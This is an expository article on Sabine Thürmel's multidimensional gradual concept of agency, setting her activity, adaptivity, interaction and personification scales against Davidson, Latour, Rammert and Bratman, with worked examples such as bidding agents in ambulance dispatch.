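# Sabine Thürmel's multidimensional gradual concept of agency for humans, robots and software agents

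## The question the scheme answers, and the earlier answers

The multidimensional gradual concept of agency is a scheme for classifying people, robots and computer programs by their capacity to act. Sabine Thürmel, a philosopher of technology at the Technical University of Munich, first published it in 2012 and expanded it over the next few years. Philosophers and sociologists have mostly treated agency either as something an entity has or lacks, or as a single scale with humans at the top. Thürmel instead places each entity on several graded scales: how active it is, how far it can adapt, how it communicates with others, and whether it can treat them as having dispositions or goals of their own. Designers and researchers can use the same scales to compare a paramedic, a rescue robot and a bidding program that work together in one system.

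### Who acts when people and programs work together

Thürmel repeatedly uses disaster response as an example. Researchers in the ALADDIN project, on which the computer scientist Nicholas Jennings reported in 2010, built a demonstrator that coordinates emergency services through electronic markets. Suppose a program represents each ambulance in such a market. When a call comes in from a collapsed building, each program calculates a bid based on its ambulance's distance, equipment and current load, and the best bid gets the job. A human dispatcher steps in only in cases the rules don't cover, such as when two crews need the same helicopter.

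An ambulance arrives at the building, and someone asks who sent it. The dispatcher did not choose that vehicle and may not have known it was free. The programmers wrote the bidding rules long before and had never heard of this building. The program selected the ambulance, but it has no concern for the people in the rubble. It is also true that the whole arrangement sent the ambulance, but that answer does not help much if the wrong one comes next time.

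The bidding program is a software agent, which is a program that pursues set goals with some independence and can interact with other programs or with people. Michael Wooldridge and Jennings gave the usual list of its features in 1995, and the Berlin sociologist Rammert (2008) repeats it in *Where the action is*: relative autonomy, reactivity to the environment, pro-activeness and sociability. A multi-agent system consists of many such agents, sometimes including robots, that interact without full central control to simulate something or solve a problem. If engineers connect the system to sensors and to devices that move or switch things, it becomes part of a cyber-physical system, which observes its physical surroundings, processes what it registers and intervenes. Thürmel's standard examples are smart energy grids and distributed health monitoring. Engineers first run these systems as simulations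 and later let them control real processes, so the same program may coordinate simulated ambulances and later real ones.

Thürmel uses the term "participatory turn" for the shift in which such artefacts stop being mere tools and become partners in interaction. *Participation in Smart Systems* bases this claim on the freedom that designers leave in their programs. At run time, that freedom can result in individual acts, acts on someone's mandate, or collaboration. Agents may form coalitions, and the people around them may develop new practices and policies in response.

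Thürmel defines participation in this sense as communicative involvement in a computer-mediated, often open organisation that pursues a predefined goal. Participants need not have chosen the goal, and in most of the applications she had in mind, programmers had fixed the software agents' commitment to it in advance. She does not treat the partners as equals. She writes that people and technical agents have different cognitive systems and degrees of freedom, and that their spheres of experience overlap only partly. The turn is therefore a claim about the division of labour. It leaves open how much agency each partner has, which is the question her scheme is meant to answer.

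### The texts

Thürmel was writing about computer-made environments by 1994, the date of a paper on the ethics of virtual reality listed on Philosophie.ch's *Sabine Thürmel* page. The scheme first appeared in "A multi-dimensional agency concept for social computing systems", in the proceedings of the 2012 AISB/IACAP world congress (pages 87–91), a joint meeting of two societies for artificial intelligence and for computing and philosophy. Thürmel (2013) turned it into a 243-page doctoral dissertation in German, *Die partizipative Wende* ("The participatory turn"), which Verlag Dr. Hut published in Munich. The subtitle refers to a multidimensional, gradual concept of the agency of human and non-human actors. The library's keywords include cyborgs, service robots and multi-agent systems.

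*Participation in Smart Systems* is a short workshop paper from about the same time, and Thürmel consulted its web references in November 2013. It covers the turn, commitment to joint action and software that misbehaves, but not the scales. The main English statement is her 2015 chapter, "The Participatory Turn", in Catrin Misselhorn's volume *Collective Agency and Cooperation in Natural and Artificial Systems*. Another Springer chapter, also later than the dissertation, gives a shorter version for readers interested in agent-based simulation and adds a discussion of emergence, the appearance of new patterns that are not in any single agent's rules. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists "Potentiality and Actuality of Sociotechnical Environments" in the proceedings of the twenty-third World Congress of Philosophy (volume 64, pages 83–87), dated 2018. That congress met in 2013, so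 the paper probably belongs with the earlier ones.

### Agency as all or nothing

In the standard philosophical account, given by Donald Davidson in "Agency" (1971), a person is the agent of an event if what the person did was intentional under some description. Someone who spills a cup of coffee, believing it to be tea, intends to spill the contents of the cup, so spilling the coffee is that person's action, though a mistaken one. If somebody else jogs the person's arm, the spill is not intentional under any description, and the person holding the cup has not acted. Intentions require beliefs and desires. On the usual reading a bidding program has neither, so only people acted in the ambulance rescue, and the program was an elaborate instrument.

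In their 2002 essay *Technik und Handeln*, Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer sum up this outlook in the slogan that people act and machines only function, then dispute both halves. People also function, since biology, psychology and sociology have each shown how much of human conduct comes from inheritance, unconscious drives or social mechanisms that nobody intended. And some machines do more than carry out commands. When a driver presses an intelligent brake, the on-board computer compares speed, vehicle weight and the grip of all four wheels and replaces the driver's command with a new one that prevents a skid. They argue that the driver, chips and programs then share control over the braking.

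Neither half of the attack quite succeeds against Davidson. Rammert suggests in passing that, if one counted, only five per cent of what people do would qualify as action with reflected intentions. He gives a reference for the figure but doesn't describe any count. Davidson, however, never required reflection, and a bank clerk who hands over five notes out of habit still does it on purpose. A defender of the standard view can answer the brake example by saying that the driver meant to stop and used a very good brake.

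The two sociologists argue better when they change the question and ask when people in fact treat something as an actor. They compare this change to Alan Turing's test, which replaced the question of whether computers think with an observable one about how people judge a hidden partner. Schulz-Schaeffer (2008), in *Deutung und Delegation*, starts from a news report about an American who shot his laptop in anger. Punishing a computer makes sense only to someone who takes it, however briefly, for the author of what it did. Such cases are good evidence about attribution, but Davidson's question was whether the attribution is correct, which is a separate matter.

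Other philosophers still treated agency as a yes-or-no matter but changed the criteria. In "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders dropped the requirement of intentions and set three criteria, applied relative to a chosen way of describing the system. An agent is interactive if it and its environment can act on each other. It is autonomous if it can change its own state without a direct outside cause. It is adaptable if its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state. A program that revises its bidding rule after every lost auction meets all three criteria. So does the dispatcher, and the criteria provide no way to measure how much the two differ. Floridi and Sanders wanted to know whether an artificial system can be a source of good or evil, and a threshold is enough for that. Someone deciding which tasks to give to which partner needs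 a finer comparison. Dissatisfaction with yes-or-no answers persists. The abstract of a 2026 chapter, available on PhilPeople, describes modern AI systems as neither traditional tools nor full-blown agents, with varying combinations of the properties that matter for agency.

In her 2015 chapter, Thürmel cites neither Davidson nor the 2004 paper, although she relies on Floridi's later work. She argues mainly against two positions from the sociology of technology, both of which already include the claim that machines can act in some sense.

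### Latour's flat agency

Crowley, in *Accidental Agents*, describes current theory as deadlocked between those who tie agency to conscious intention and will and those who distribute it across groupings of humans and nonhumans. Bruno Latour, a French sociologist of science, is the best-known figure in the second camp. He developed actor-network theory with Michel Callon and others. The theory describes science and technology as networks of people, devices, texts and materials, and uses one vocabulary for all of them. Its basic unit is the actant, which Latour defines as "something that acts or to which activity is granted by others" (quoted on Critical Posthumanism, a website on posthumanist thought).

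Latour's 1988 article on a door-closer illustrates his approach. The owner of a building can hire a porter to shut the door after visitors or install a hydraulic device to do it. If the device's spring is too stiff, it also forces people to walk through in a certain way and shuts out the frail. Both the porter and the spring affect what visitors do, and Latour saw no reason to describe them in different terms. An actor-network study of the rescue would treat dispatcher, program, radio and ambulance alike and trace how each altered what the others did. Latour called the forming of such links "translation". The researcher's task is to reopen networks so stable that nobody notices them any more.

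Researchers in technology studies disagreed about the role of artefacts. According to Brey (2005), the field has many cases in which artefacts seem to prescribe behaviour or constrain political arrangements, but its social constructivists trace the alleged properties of artefacts to the actions and interpretations of social groups.

Thürmel has three complaints about Latour. His idea of technology is conventional, she writes, and his studies leave out smart machines and multi-agent systems. He also looks only at systems in operation, whereas she wants to separate agency, which is a potential that the design determines, from action, which is what a running system does. And he doesn't distinguish between a system running in a test environment and the same system controlling things in the real world, although a plane crash in a simulator is very different from a real one. All three complaints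 come from an engineer's impatience with the image of the black box. Somebody specified the software agent, so an observer can read the specification instead of having to follow the agent around.

Latour denied in *Reassembling the Social* (2005) that he had declared humans and things equal, although Thürmel reads him that way, so the charge of flatness needs some care. He explained symmetry as not assuming in advance that human intention works in one way and matter in another. This is hard to fault as a rule of method, and a researcher following it could still record very different effects for the simulated crash and the real one. But it does not provide the two things Thürmel wants, a ranking and a forecast of what a system could do under conditions nobody has yet observed. Rammert had already objected on sociological grounds. He credits actor-network theory with bringing things back into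 the analysis, but finds in it "a certain blindness towards observable actions and interactions" and too little attention to how people make sense of what happens.

### Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer's three levels

Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer wanted to avoid both the view that only humans have agency and Latour's flat view. They started from the British sociologist Anthony Giddens's description of action in three layers: the actor makes a difference to a state of affairs, could have done otherwise, and can explain the action if asked. Giddens treated these layers as features of human action, but Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer turned them into separate levels of agency, each with its own range of degrees, and left open what kind of thing can have agency at each level.

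| Level | Lowest degree | Highest degree |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | a short irritation of what is going on | lasting restructuring of action |
| Contingency | choice among preselected options | actions the entity generates itself |
| Intentionality | ascription of simple dispositions | guidance by a complex vocabulary of meaning |

At the level of causality, a cash machine and a bank clerk do the same thing, since both hand over the money. The second level, contingency, applies when a system can proceed in more than one way and its user can no longer treat it as a plain instrument. The third level, intentionality, is harder to apply to machines. Rammert concedes that a chess program cannot literally intend to win, but programmers can build it as if it had intentions, and software agents do coordinate with one another using a vocabulary of beliefs, desires and intentions.

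The levels are half of the theory, and the other half concerns the unit that acts. Rammert asks who flies an Airbus full of tourists to Tenerife, a case with the same structure as the ambulance case. The captain, who is the obvious answer, depends on a co-pilot, a radio operator and flight controllers, and the airline planned the route. For most of the flight, the autopilot measures, calculates and corrects height, speed and direction. The automatic landing system sometimes even restricts the pilot from intervening. Rammert concludes that agency is distributed over the whole mixed constellation and that researchers should study it as a whole.

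In a 2011 working paper that Thürmel quotes at length, Rammert calls the machines' agency "a practical fiction that has real consequences". He says that people build, describe and understand such systems adequately by treating them as agents, and that this agency is not merely an illusion or a metaphor.

### Thürmel's objections to the three levels

Thürmel's most specific objection is that this approach gives only snapshots of agency and leaves out how an individual's capabilities develop. She says it excludes even trial-and-error learning, of which many machines and animals are capable. Rammert's own papers do not fully support this objection, since they do discuss learning. The 2008 paper, which Thürmel cites, names case-based learning, the reuse of earlier cases to solve new ones, as something that sets software agents apart from classical machines. Rammert (2003), in *Technik in Aktion*,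 had already counted learning from past experience among the reasons why newer machines look autonomous. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer also mention service robots that store new solutions and so, in a certain way, learn. A narrower objection still holds, because these texts treat learning as a reason for ranking a machine higher and never as something to measure in its own right. Two systems that differ only in how well they learn can therefore end up on the same level.

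She also calls the model one-dimensional. This is a little unfair to a scheme with three levels and a range of degrees within each, but it does reflect a choice Rammert made. The 2003 paper distinguishes four respects in which machines have become more active: movement, execution of work, sensing and information processing. Rammert then merges all four into one five-step scale because modern devices increasingly combine them and because he cares about the performance of the whole system. Schrape (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Social Action*, a recent overview from the same sociological tradition, also distinguishes levels, in this case five, and relates them to current AI.

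Two invented systems show what a single scale loses. One is a solitary chess program that improves with every game. The other is a fleet of delivery robots that follow fixed rules and signal to each other at junctions. The top step in the 2008 version of Rammert's scale is "co-operative", so the robots rank above the chess program even though they don't learn. Thürmel can say that the program is ahead in adaptivity and the robots in interaction, without ranking one above the other overall. This seems to be her strongest point against Rammert, and it holds even if he overlooked nothing.

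Her third objection is that Rammert's theory still draws a sharp line between people and machines, with real intentional agency on one side and a fiction on the other. The texts partly support her. Rammert says that the third level belongs to human beings as long as intentionality is by definition reserved for conscious actors. In the same passage, however, he argues against any "substantial definition of action" and proposes to watch where people use intentional vocabulary to control or interpret the conduct of humans or objects. Thürmel herself reserves self-conscious intentional behaviour for humans for the foreseeable future, so the two hardly differ on how large the gap is.

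They do differ on what entitles anyone to call a machine an agent. Thürmel finds the talk of fiction vague. (She mostly writes "pragmatic fiction", though the passages she quotes have "practical".) In her view, a technical system's agency rests on its engineers' conceptual model, and describing the system as an agent means choosing a level of abstraction, Floridi's term for the set of variables through which one observes it. An observer who knows the model can estimate what the system will do before it acts. She contrasts this with sociologists who identify agency by observing systems in use, but the contrast is too neat. Rammert insists that a device's rank depends on a precise description of its equipment and the connections between its parts. A brake can be a simple tool, or it can be a cooperating system if it has sensors, a computer and communication between the wheels. The 2003 paper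 calls for social scientists to help build technical systems as well as criticise them. Thürmel's confidence in design knowledge also suits agents with written rules better than trained neural networks, whose behaviour is much harder to predict from their specifications.

Thürmel keeps much of what she criticises. She takes from Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer the idea that agency has degrees, and like them she refuses to sort entities by what they are made of. Rammert's steps from passive to self-activating technology supply most of her activity scale, and she uses his level of contingency to explain the scale's "active" step. She also adopts his picture of a relation between people and machines that runs from fixed instrumental use to flexible partnership. She leaves his highest step, cooperation, out of the activity scale and covers it with separate scales for interaction and for the personification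 of others, which is an entity's capacity to treat its partners as having dispositions, goals or minds.

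## Placing a single machine or person on the scales

Before using the scales in Thürmel's scheme, one has to decide which features of an entity to observe and whether to classify a kind of thing or a single specimen at a particular moment. The activity and adaptivity scales describe what an entity can do by itself, and they are enough for placing a single machine or person. The scales for interaction and for the personification of others matter once several entities act together.

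### Choosing a level of abstraction

Floridi defines a level of abstraction as a "specific set of typed variables, intuitively representable as an interface", which determines what data are available to an observer. A typed variable is one with a stated range of values, such as a temperature in degrees or a yes-or-no entry for whether a bid won. A level of abstraction is like a car's dashboard, which shows speed and fuel and leaves out nearly everything else about the car. A driver who looks only at the dashboard can draw conclusions only about speed and fuel.

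The designer of the program that bids for ambulance jobs would want variables for distance, current load and the bidding rule. A sociologist might ignore the bidding rule and record how often dispatchers overrule the program. A lawyer would need to know who authorised it to commit an ambulance, and within what limits. Thürmel names these three perspectives, although her lawyer is a "legal engineer", who might, for example, use simulations to develop policies against tax evasion. She says that their levels of abstraction are related but need not be identical. Following Floridi, she adds that choosing a level commits a theory to a certain interpretation of its objects. For example, the lawyer's description of the program contains mandates that the designer's may leave out.

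The agency scales are a set of variables of this kind, and through them the bidding program and the dispatcher look like the same sort of thing. Thürmel uses this approach in place of Rammert's "practical fiction". In *A Multi-Dimensional Agency Concept for Social Computing Systems* (2012), she writes that a pragmatic fiction is essentially a manner of speaking, whereas a level of abstraction corresponds to a functional abstraction. Describing a program as an agent leaves out most of the program, but other people can check the values of the variables that remain. The method includes no test for when the agency variables are worth using, so one can place even a hammer on the scales, though there is little to gain from it.

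Observations at the same level can differ because the software runs in a different environment or because somebody runs a different version of the system, for instance with people in place of the software agents. Running different versions lets a researcher use the same variables to compare a rescue exercise staffed only by humans with a simulated one.

### A type or a running instance

The next decision relies on a distinction from the German philosopher Christoph Hubig, who treats technology as a medium with two tiers. The first tier is the range of ends people could pursue with a technology, and the second is their realisation of some of those ends by using it. Thürmel places a program's specification on the first tier, which she calls potentiality, and each run of the program on the second, which she calls actuality. The abstract of her World Congress paper on PhilPeople presents computer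 simulations as a demonstration of how the two can be linked.

To classify a type of entity, the user records the most that it can do on each scale. Thürmel calls the resulting list a value tuple, which marks a point in a space with one axis for each scale. To classify a running instance, the user records what it is doing now and adds a time stamp. The tuple changes whenever the agent's state changes. Both classifications are needed so that people still count as agents while they sleep. A sleeping dispatcher scores close to nothing on activity as an instance, but is at the top of the scale as a member of the type "adult human".

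For machines, the maximum comes from the design. Engineers often begin with a metaphor, such as an ant colony or an auction, turn it into a conceptual model and then write a specification. People have no specification, so a user of the scales has to estimate the human maximum from what people have done so far. Thürmel finds this observer's method insufficient when sociologists apply it to machines.

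In Thürmel's terms, a program has virtual actuality when it runs in a testbed and real actuality when it controls physical processes in real time. In her 2012 paper, the time-stamped tuple reflects one or the other depending on where the program runs, but it has no separate entry for the environment. A bidding agent could therefore have the same values in a test on Monday and in a real flood on Friday. Since Thürmel faults Latour for neglecting this difference, users of her scheme ought to record the environment next to the tuple.

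Hubig's condition for actuality is stricter than Thürmel's. In a passage she quotes, he says that a technical system becomes a reality only when someone identifies it as relevant for agency and embeds it in "concrete contexts of action". A program that runs overnight in a laboratory, with nobody relying on the result, might not meet that condition, but Thürmel counts every run as actual. Her looser reading is probably better for engineers, who need to classify systems while still testing them.

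### The activity scale

The activity scale measures how far an entity's behaviour originates in the entity itself. The most detailed version, in the 2015 chapter, has six steps. Thürmel gives no numbers, so the ones in the table were added for the example below.

| Step | What it takes | Thürmel's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 Passive | nothing | hammers, nails, road bumpers |
| 1 Semi-active | a predefined behaviour that runs once somebody starts it | hydraulic pumps, compilers, basic help assistants |
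| 2 Reactive | the same output whenever the input is the same | heating systems, swarm intelligence systems |
| 3 Active | a choice between alternatives: perceive, plan, act | robots, automatic bid agents in high-frequency trading |
| 4 Proactive | anticipation of what others will do: perceive, predict, (re)plan, act | process control in traffic systems |
| 5 Goal-setting | setting and pursuing its own goals, with self-monitoring and self-control | humans |

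The upper-middle steps are the clearest, because Thürmel ties them to a minimal internal organisation. A bid agent that works out a price from its own stock and the current market is active. If it also estimates what a rival will bid next and changes its plan accordingly, it is proactive. An engineer could tell which it is by reading the code.

The lower steps are less clearly defined. A compiler, which translates a programmer's text into instructions for the machine, also gives the same output for the same input, so this consistency can't be what separates reactive from semi-active things. Presumably the difference is feedback, since a heating system keeps taking readings from the room while it runs. Another of Thürmel's examples of reactive technology is ant colony optimisation, a method for finding short routes. Simulated ants usually choose paths at random, with a preference for those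 that earlier ants have marked, so two runs on the same problem can turn out differently. The method fits the reactive step only if "reactive" means responding to the local situation without a plan, which seems the more workable reading.

The gap between steps 4 and 5, at the top of the activity scale, is wide. In her workshop paper on smart systems, Thürmel describes a capacity that falls between them, which she calls social autonomy. She takes the idea from Rino Falcone and Cristiano Castelfranchi, who studied how people delegate tasks to software. Social autonomy combines discretion in finding a solution or plan for an assigned goal with the ability to negotiate about the delegation itself, or to change it. Thürmel thought that certain software agents of the time might already have it. An agent that can bargain over its task does more than predict and replan, but it has not set a goal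 of its own. The activity scale has no step for such an agent, although a user could add one.

### The adaptivity scale

Thürmel describes adaptivity as the "plasticity of the phenotype", a phrase from biology. It means how far an entity can change its observable characteristics in response to changes around it. She counts traits that only a technical procedure makes visible as observable, so a change in a trading program's stored strategy counts even before the program makes a different trade.

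Totally rigid entities are at the bottom of this scale. Entities capable of simple conditioning are next, followed by those that learn from past experience and plan accordingly. People are at the top, revising their long-term strategies and the goals behind them through self-reflective reasoning. Thürmel defines adaptivity in terms of an internal system that links input to output. In people this is the cognitive system, and in machines it is an artificial counterpart that connects sensors to motors or other actuators. A hammer has no such system, so it can only be rigid.

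The activity and adaptivity scales are not fully independent. Something that takes in no information can't learn from it, so no entity will be both passive and highly adaptive. At the upper end, setting one's own goals (activity) and revising them (adaptivity) are nearly the same capacity, which appears on both scales. In the middle, the scales can vary independently. For example, one program can predict its rivals with a formula that never changes, while another learns from every auction without predicting anybody's behavior.

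### A worked example

Thürmel says that the granularity of her axes is only an example and that users can adjust it to the systems they want to compare, so the scores here are illustrative. Activity runs from 0 to 5, as in the table above. Adaptivity runs from 0 to 3, where 0 is rigid, 1 is conditioned, 2 is learning from experience, and 3 is self-reflective.

| Entity type | Activity | Adaptivity | Reason |
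|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | 0 | 0 | it does nothing until somebody swings it |
| Heating control | 2 | 0 | it responds to the temperature by a fixed rule |
| Trading bid agent | 3 | 2 | it chooses between bids and learns from past ones |
| Adult human | 5 | 3 | people set goals and reconsider them |

One entity ranks at least as high as another if it scores at least as high on every scale. In symbols, (a, b) ≥ (c, d) exactly when a ≥ c and b ≥ d. This rule puts the four entities in a single order from hammer to human, so one scale would have been enough to rank them.

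A traffic control system that predicts the movement of cars and replans its signals, but adapts only in a simple, conditioned way, has the tuple (4, 1). It ranks above the heating control and below the human. It scores higher than the bid agent, at (3, 2), on activity but lower on adaptivity, so neither ranks above the other. An ordering that allows such unranked pairs is called a partial order. These pairs are common even with two short scales. Six steps of activity and four of adaptivity give 24 positions, and the rule yields no ranking for 90 of the 276 possible pairs, almost a third.

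Adding a system's two scores doesn't give a meaningful total, because the numbers record only the order of the steps on each scale, and a step of activity isn't defined as equal to a step of adaptivity. Both systems total 5, but that tie depends on how finely the scales are divided. Suppose a user splits the proactive step in two, to separate systems that look one move ahead from those that look further, and the traffic system belongs in the upper half. Its tuple becomes (5, 1) and its total 6, so it now ranks above the bid agent, although neither machine has changed. Splitting the learning step instead could put the bid agent ahead. The scheme doesn't settle which capacity matters more for a job, so an engineer who needs one winner has to decide that.

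### Two thresholds

Thürmel draws two boundaries on her scales of agency. The lower one separates agents from everything else by requiring an agent to be at least reactive. In the numbers used here, that means an activity score of 2 or more, so the heating control is an agent and the hammer and the compiler are not. Floridi and Sanders set a stricter standard. They require that an agent can change its own rules, which would exclude a fixed heating control. Thürmel doesn't argue at length for the position of her boundary. A plausible reason for it is that nothing an entity does below the reactive step depends on its surroundings.

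The higher threshold separates acting from behaving. Thürmel takes it from a 2011 essay on emergence by the sociologist Peter Kappelhoff. An individual counts as capable of acting if it develops as a complex adaptive system, which processes information by rules and can use that processing to solve problems through adaptive behaviour. She chose this condition to stress what human and non-human agents have in common, and she concludes that the ability to learn and adapt is crucial for acting. She had introduced the same condition as "one option" in 2012, but dropped that qualification in the 2015 chapter.

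She gives no cut-off on the scales for this second threshold, saying only that it depends on activity levels and on adapting in a "smart" way. If that means at least 3 for activity and at least 2 for adaptivity, the bid agent acts and the heating control merely behaves. The traffic system, at (4, 1), also merely behaves because its adaptivity is too low, although it is more active than the bid agent. The threshold therefore separates the traffic system from the bid agent, even though the scales do not rank one above the other.

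Kappelhoff's condition also concerns how an individual came to be as it is, which a tuple does not record. For example, a bid agent might learn its strategy over thousands of auctions before its owner switches the learning off. It would still trade as skilfully as before, but its present adaptivity would be zero, even though it developed as an adaptive system. Thürmel does not discuss such cases. Whether the agent meets the condition probably depends on whether one is classifying the type or the running instance.

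Thürmel's scheme is closer to the all-or-nothing views than the word "gradual" suggests, because its two thresholds still give a yes or no to whether something is an agent and to whether it can act. A defender of Davidson could accept every scale and object only to where Thürmel draws the lines. The scales show that agency depends on capacities that come in degrees, but it doesn't follow that agency itself comes in degrees. Legal adulthood, for example, depends on age, which increases gradually, yet a person is either legally an adult or not. Thürmel doesn't supply the further argument needed to show that agency is different.

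The scheme does record differences that a yes-or-no classification omits. A heating control and an air traffic controller are both agents by the lower threshold, but their tuples show how little that implies about them. This detail is more useful than the classification to someone dividing up tasks, but it matters less to someone asking whether the bidding program acted at all when the ambulance set off.

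### Where the bid agent belongs

A classification procedure should give the same result when different people apply it to the same thing, or when one person applies it twice. None of the three English presentations of the scheme includes a test of this. Thürmel's examples provide a small test, because the automatic bid agent appears in more than one text.

In the 2015 chapter, Thürmel lists bid agents in high-frequency trading as active. In the shorter chapter on agent-based simulation, she writes that such an agent "proactively makes its bid" without human intervention, and she groups it with the self-driving car as something that may perform proactive actions. The shorter chapter also uses a different scale, with no semi-active step, and defines proactive entities by "self-reflective individual selection" where the 2015 chapter refers to anticipating others. Both features appear in the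 2012 paper, so the shorter chapter repeats the original wording and the 2015 chapter departs from it.

The changed definition does not explain the changed placing. Self-reflection is, if anything, harder for a trading program than predicting its rivals, so a bid agent that is only active by the 2015 standard should hardly count as proactive by the other one. Perhaps Thürmel was using "proactively" more loosely, in the sense she attributes to Rammert, who calls technology proactive when it runs programs that activate themselves. If the steps were numbered from zero, the bid agent would happen to get a 3 in both versions, because the other version has no semi-active step and "proactive" is therefore one place lower.

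A machine's placement also affects whether it meets the higher threshold. In the shorter chapter, Thürmel writes that a robot pet may display active "behavior", whereas the bid agent and the car may perform proactive "actions". If she chose those words deliberately, the line between behaving and acting lies just below the proactive step, and a bid agent that is merely active would be behaving rather than acting.

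Thürmel could reply that she always meant the granularity to be adjustable. This partly resolves the problem of the missing step, since merging two neighbouring steps never reverses the order of two entities. However, the compiler becomes an agent if semi-active things are merged with the reactive ones, and remains a tool if they are merged with the passive ones. The active and proactive steps also exist in both versions of the scale, so changing the granularity cannot move the same program between them.

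A better defence is that "bid agent" covers many designs. Some trading programs model their competitors and others follow the price, and Thürmel may have had different ones in mind. In that case the fault is in the examples, which are too coarse, and not in the scales. A user can avoid the problem by stating the definitions along with the tuple and describing the type narrowly enough. Under the 2015 definition, the bid agent's step then depends on whether the program contains a model of what other traders will do next, which an engineer can check.

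## Placing machines and people that act together

Thürmel derives joint agency, the capacity of several entities to act together, from four scales: activity, adaptivity, how an entity communicates, and how it regards the entities it deals with. She adds the last two because two ambulance programs can have the same scores for activity and adaptivity and still be unable to help each other if neither can send the other a message.

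### The interaction scale

By interaction, Thürmel means coordination through communication. Her 2015 chapter describes five steps, numbered here for use in the examples below.

| Step | How the entity communicates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 None | it exchanges no messages | a hammer |
| 1 Posting | it leaves information for others to pick up later | bulletin boards in social networks |
| 2 Hard-wired | it cooperates through a fixed, built-in mechanism | a swarm of simulated ants |
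| 3 Scripted | it exchanges messages of a predefined form | electronic auctions |
| 4 Unscripted | it communicates about whatever the task demands | crews talking over the radio |

Step 1, posting, fits badly with the other steps because it describes when messages arrive, while they describe how much of the exchange somebody fixed beforehand. Two paramedics who leave each other notes on a board are posting, but they can write anything the job requires, so it seems best to ignore the timing and give them a 4. Thürmel's shorter chapter on agent-based simulation avoids the problem because its scale has only uncommunicative, hard-wired and ad hoc steps.

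A higher step is not always better for the job. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) describes a trade-off between fixing meanings in a small language and allowing free expression in a large one. An auction bid contains little more than a price, so it is hard to misread, but a bidder can't use it to warn that a bridge has flooded. Crews on the radio can give that warning, but they can also misunderstand each other because two parties may use the same word to mean different things.

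Partners can communicate only in ways that both can handle, so a pair scores no higher on this scale than its lower-scoring member. A dispatcher at 4 and a bidding program at 3 have to communicate by script.

### Personification of others

Thürmel takes the name of her fourth scale from the legal theorist Gunther Teubner, who in 2006 called the personification of non-humans "a strategy of dealing with the uncertainty about the identity of the other". Someone negotiating with an unfamiliar program can't see inside it, but can form expectations by treating it as a party with interests. Thürmel compares this strategy to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, predicting what a thing will do by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. People take this stance when they play chess against a computer.

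Teubner and Dennett were mostly discussing how people treat machines. Thürmel asks how well a machine can attribute desires and other mental states to people. A rescue robot scores on this scale if it expects a medic to turn left because the medic wants the stretcher, whether or not the robot itself has a mind.

| Step | What the entity attributes to others | Thürmel's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 None | nothing | most machines and software |
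| 1 Dispositions | a tendency to behave in a certain way | game-theoretic programs, some robots |
| 2 Perception and goals | seeing things and wanting things | great apes |
| 3 Intentions | acting on purpose | infants who take part in shared actions |
| 4 Minds | thoughts and beliefs of their own | people who act collectively |

The upper steps come from the psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues, who compared apes with young children. In 2008 Josep Call and Tomasello concluded that chimpanzees understand what others see and want, but lack a full human understanding of belief and desire. The group later found that chimpanzees help others reach things but are less inclined to share food or offer useful information. Working together also led children, but not chimpanzees, to share the rewards equally. Thürmel uses these comparisons to show engineers what lies between a person and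 a program that doesn't model anyone, though she doesn't expect machines to repeat human evolution.

However, the comparisons mix understanding a partner with being willing to cooperate. A chimpanzee that keeps the food may understand its partner well but not want to share. Thürmel's scale covers only understanding, so a skilled fraudster belongs at the top of it. In *Participation in Smart Systems*, Thürmel mentions that programmers can build "mischievous" agents that spread false information when it suits them.

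Thürmel also credits great apes with "joint intentionality", which she treats as a basis for group decisions among egoists. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science instead treats the ways humans operate together as a "we" as special compared with the cooperation of other animals. A user of the scale doesn't need to settle this disagreement, because step 2 requires only an understanding of perception and goals.

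### From swarms to partnerships

Thürmel orders the ways of acting together from simple to demanding, starting with swarms, but gives no exact values. Simulated ants need a hard-wired way of marking paths but no awareness of one another. Each ant follows a fixed rule, yet the colony finds shorter routes over time, so it is more adaptive than any of its members. The shorter chapter allows for this by distinguishing adaptation by individuals, groups and whole systems. Anyone using the scales should therefore say whether a tuple describes the ant or the colony.

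Instrumental relations between a person and a machine come next. The relation is fixed in a cyborg and temporary in a person wearing a powered exoskeleton. In delegation, a person hands a task to a program that works within set limits, such as one that sorts mail or sells goods. A flexible partnership is more demanding because the partners redistribute work as they go. They need unscripted communication and at least some expectation of what the others can do and are likely to do.

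Thürmel places loosely coupled adaptive systems at the far end of her list, with disaster recovery and predator-prey relations as examples. The second example is odd in a list of ways to act together, because predators and prey adapt to each other but have no joint project. At this point the list seems to rank systems by their overall complexity instead of by how far their members cooperate.

### Bratman's test

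The philosopher Michael Bratman distinguishes acting together from merely adjusting to each other. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, borrows an example from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, in which people on a crowded pavement respond to one another and avoid collisions but aren't walking together. His 1992 paper named three features of what he calls shared cooperative activity. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, lists them as mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support. The participants' plans must also fit together. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, two people who intend to paint a house together don't yet share an intention, because one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple.

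In his 2022 lecture, Bratman builds shared intention out of ordinary individual intentions. When two people share an intention to travel to Boston, each intends that they go together, partly because of the other's intention and by way of plans that fit together. Each will persist as long as the other does, and all this is more or less in the open. Each is then committed to supporting the other, even without a promise. If one traveller knows that the other can't manage the luggage, refusing to help would mean intending an end while neglecting a necessary means to it. Bratman counts that as a failure of rationality, whether or not it also breaks a duty.

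Thürmel adopts the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie's distinction between two kinds of commitment that partners may have. Individual commitments depend on each other and rest on practical rationality, while joint commitments bring obligations and entitlements. Thürmel thinks people can have both, whereas the technical agents of her time could have the first kind without necessarily having the second. Gilbert holds that obligations belong to joint activity as such, and that no participant may drop out without the others' agreement. On her view, machines with only individual commitments do not act jointly. Bratman replies that admirers of the novelist Ayn Rand could insist on having no obligations to each other and still play in a string quartet. On his view, a lack of obligations would not prevent machines from acting jointly.

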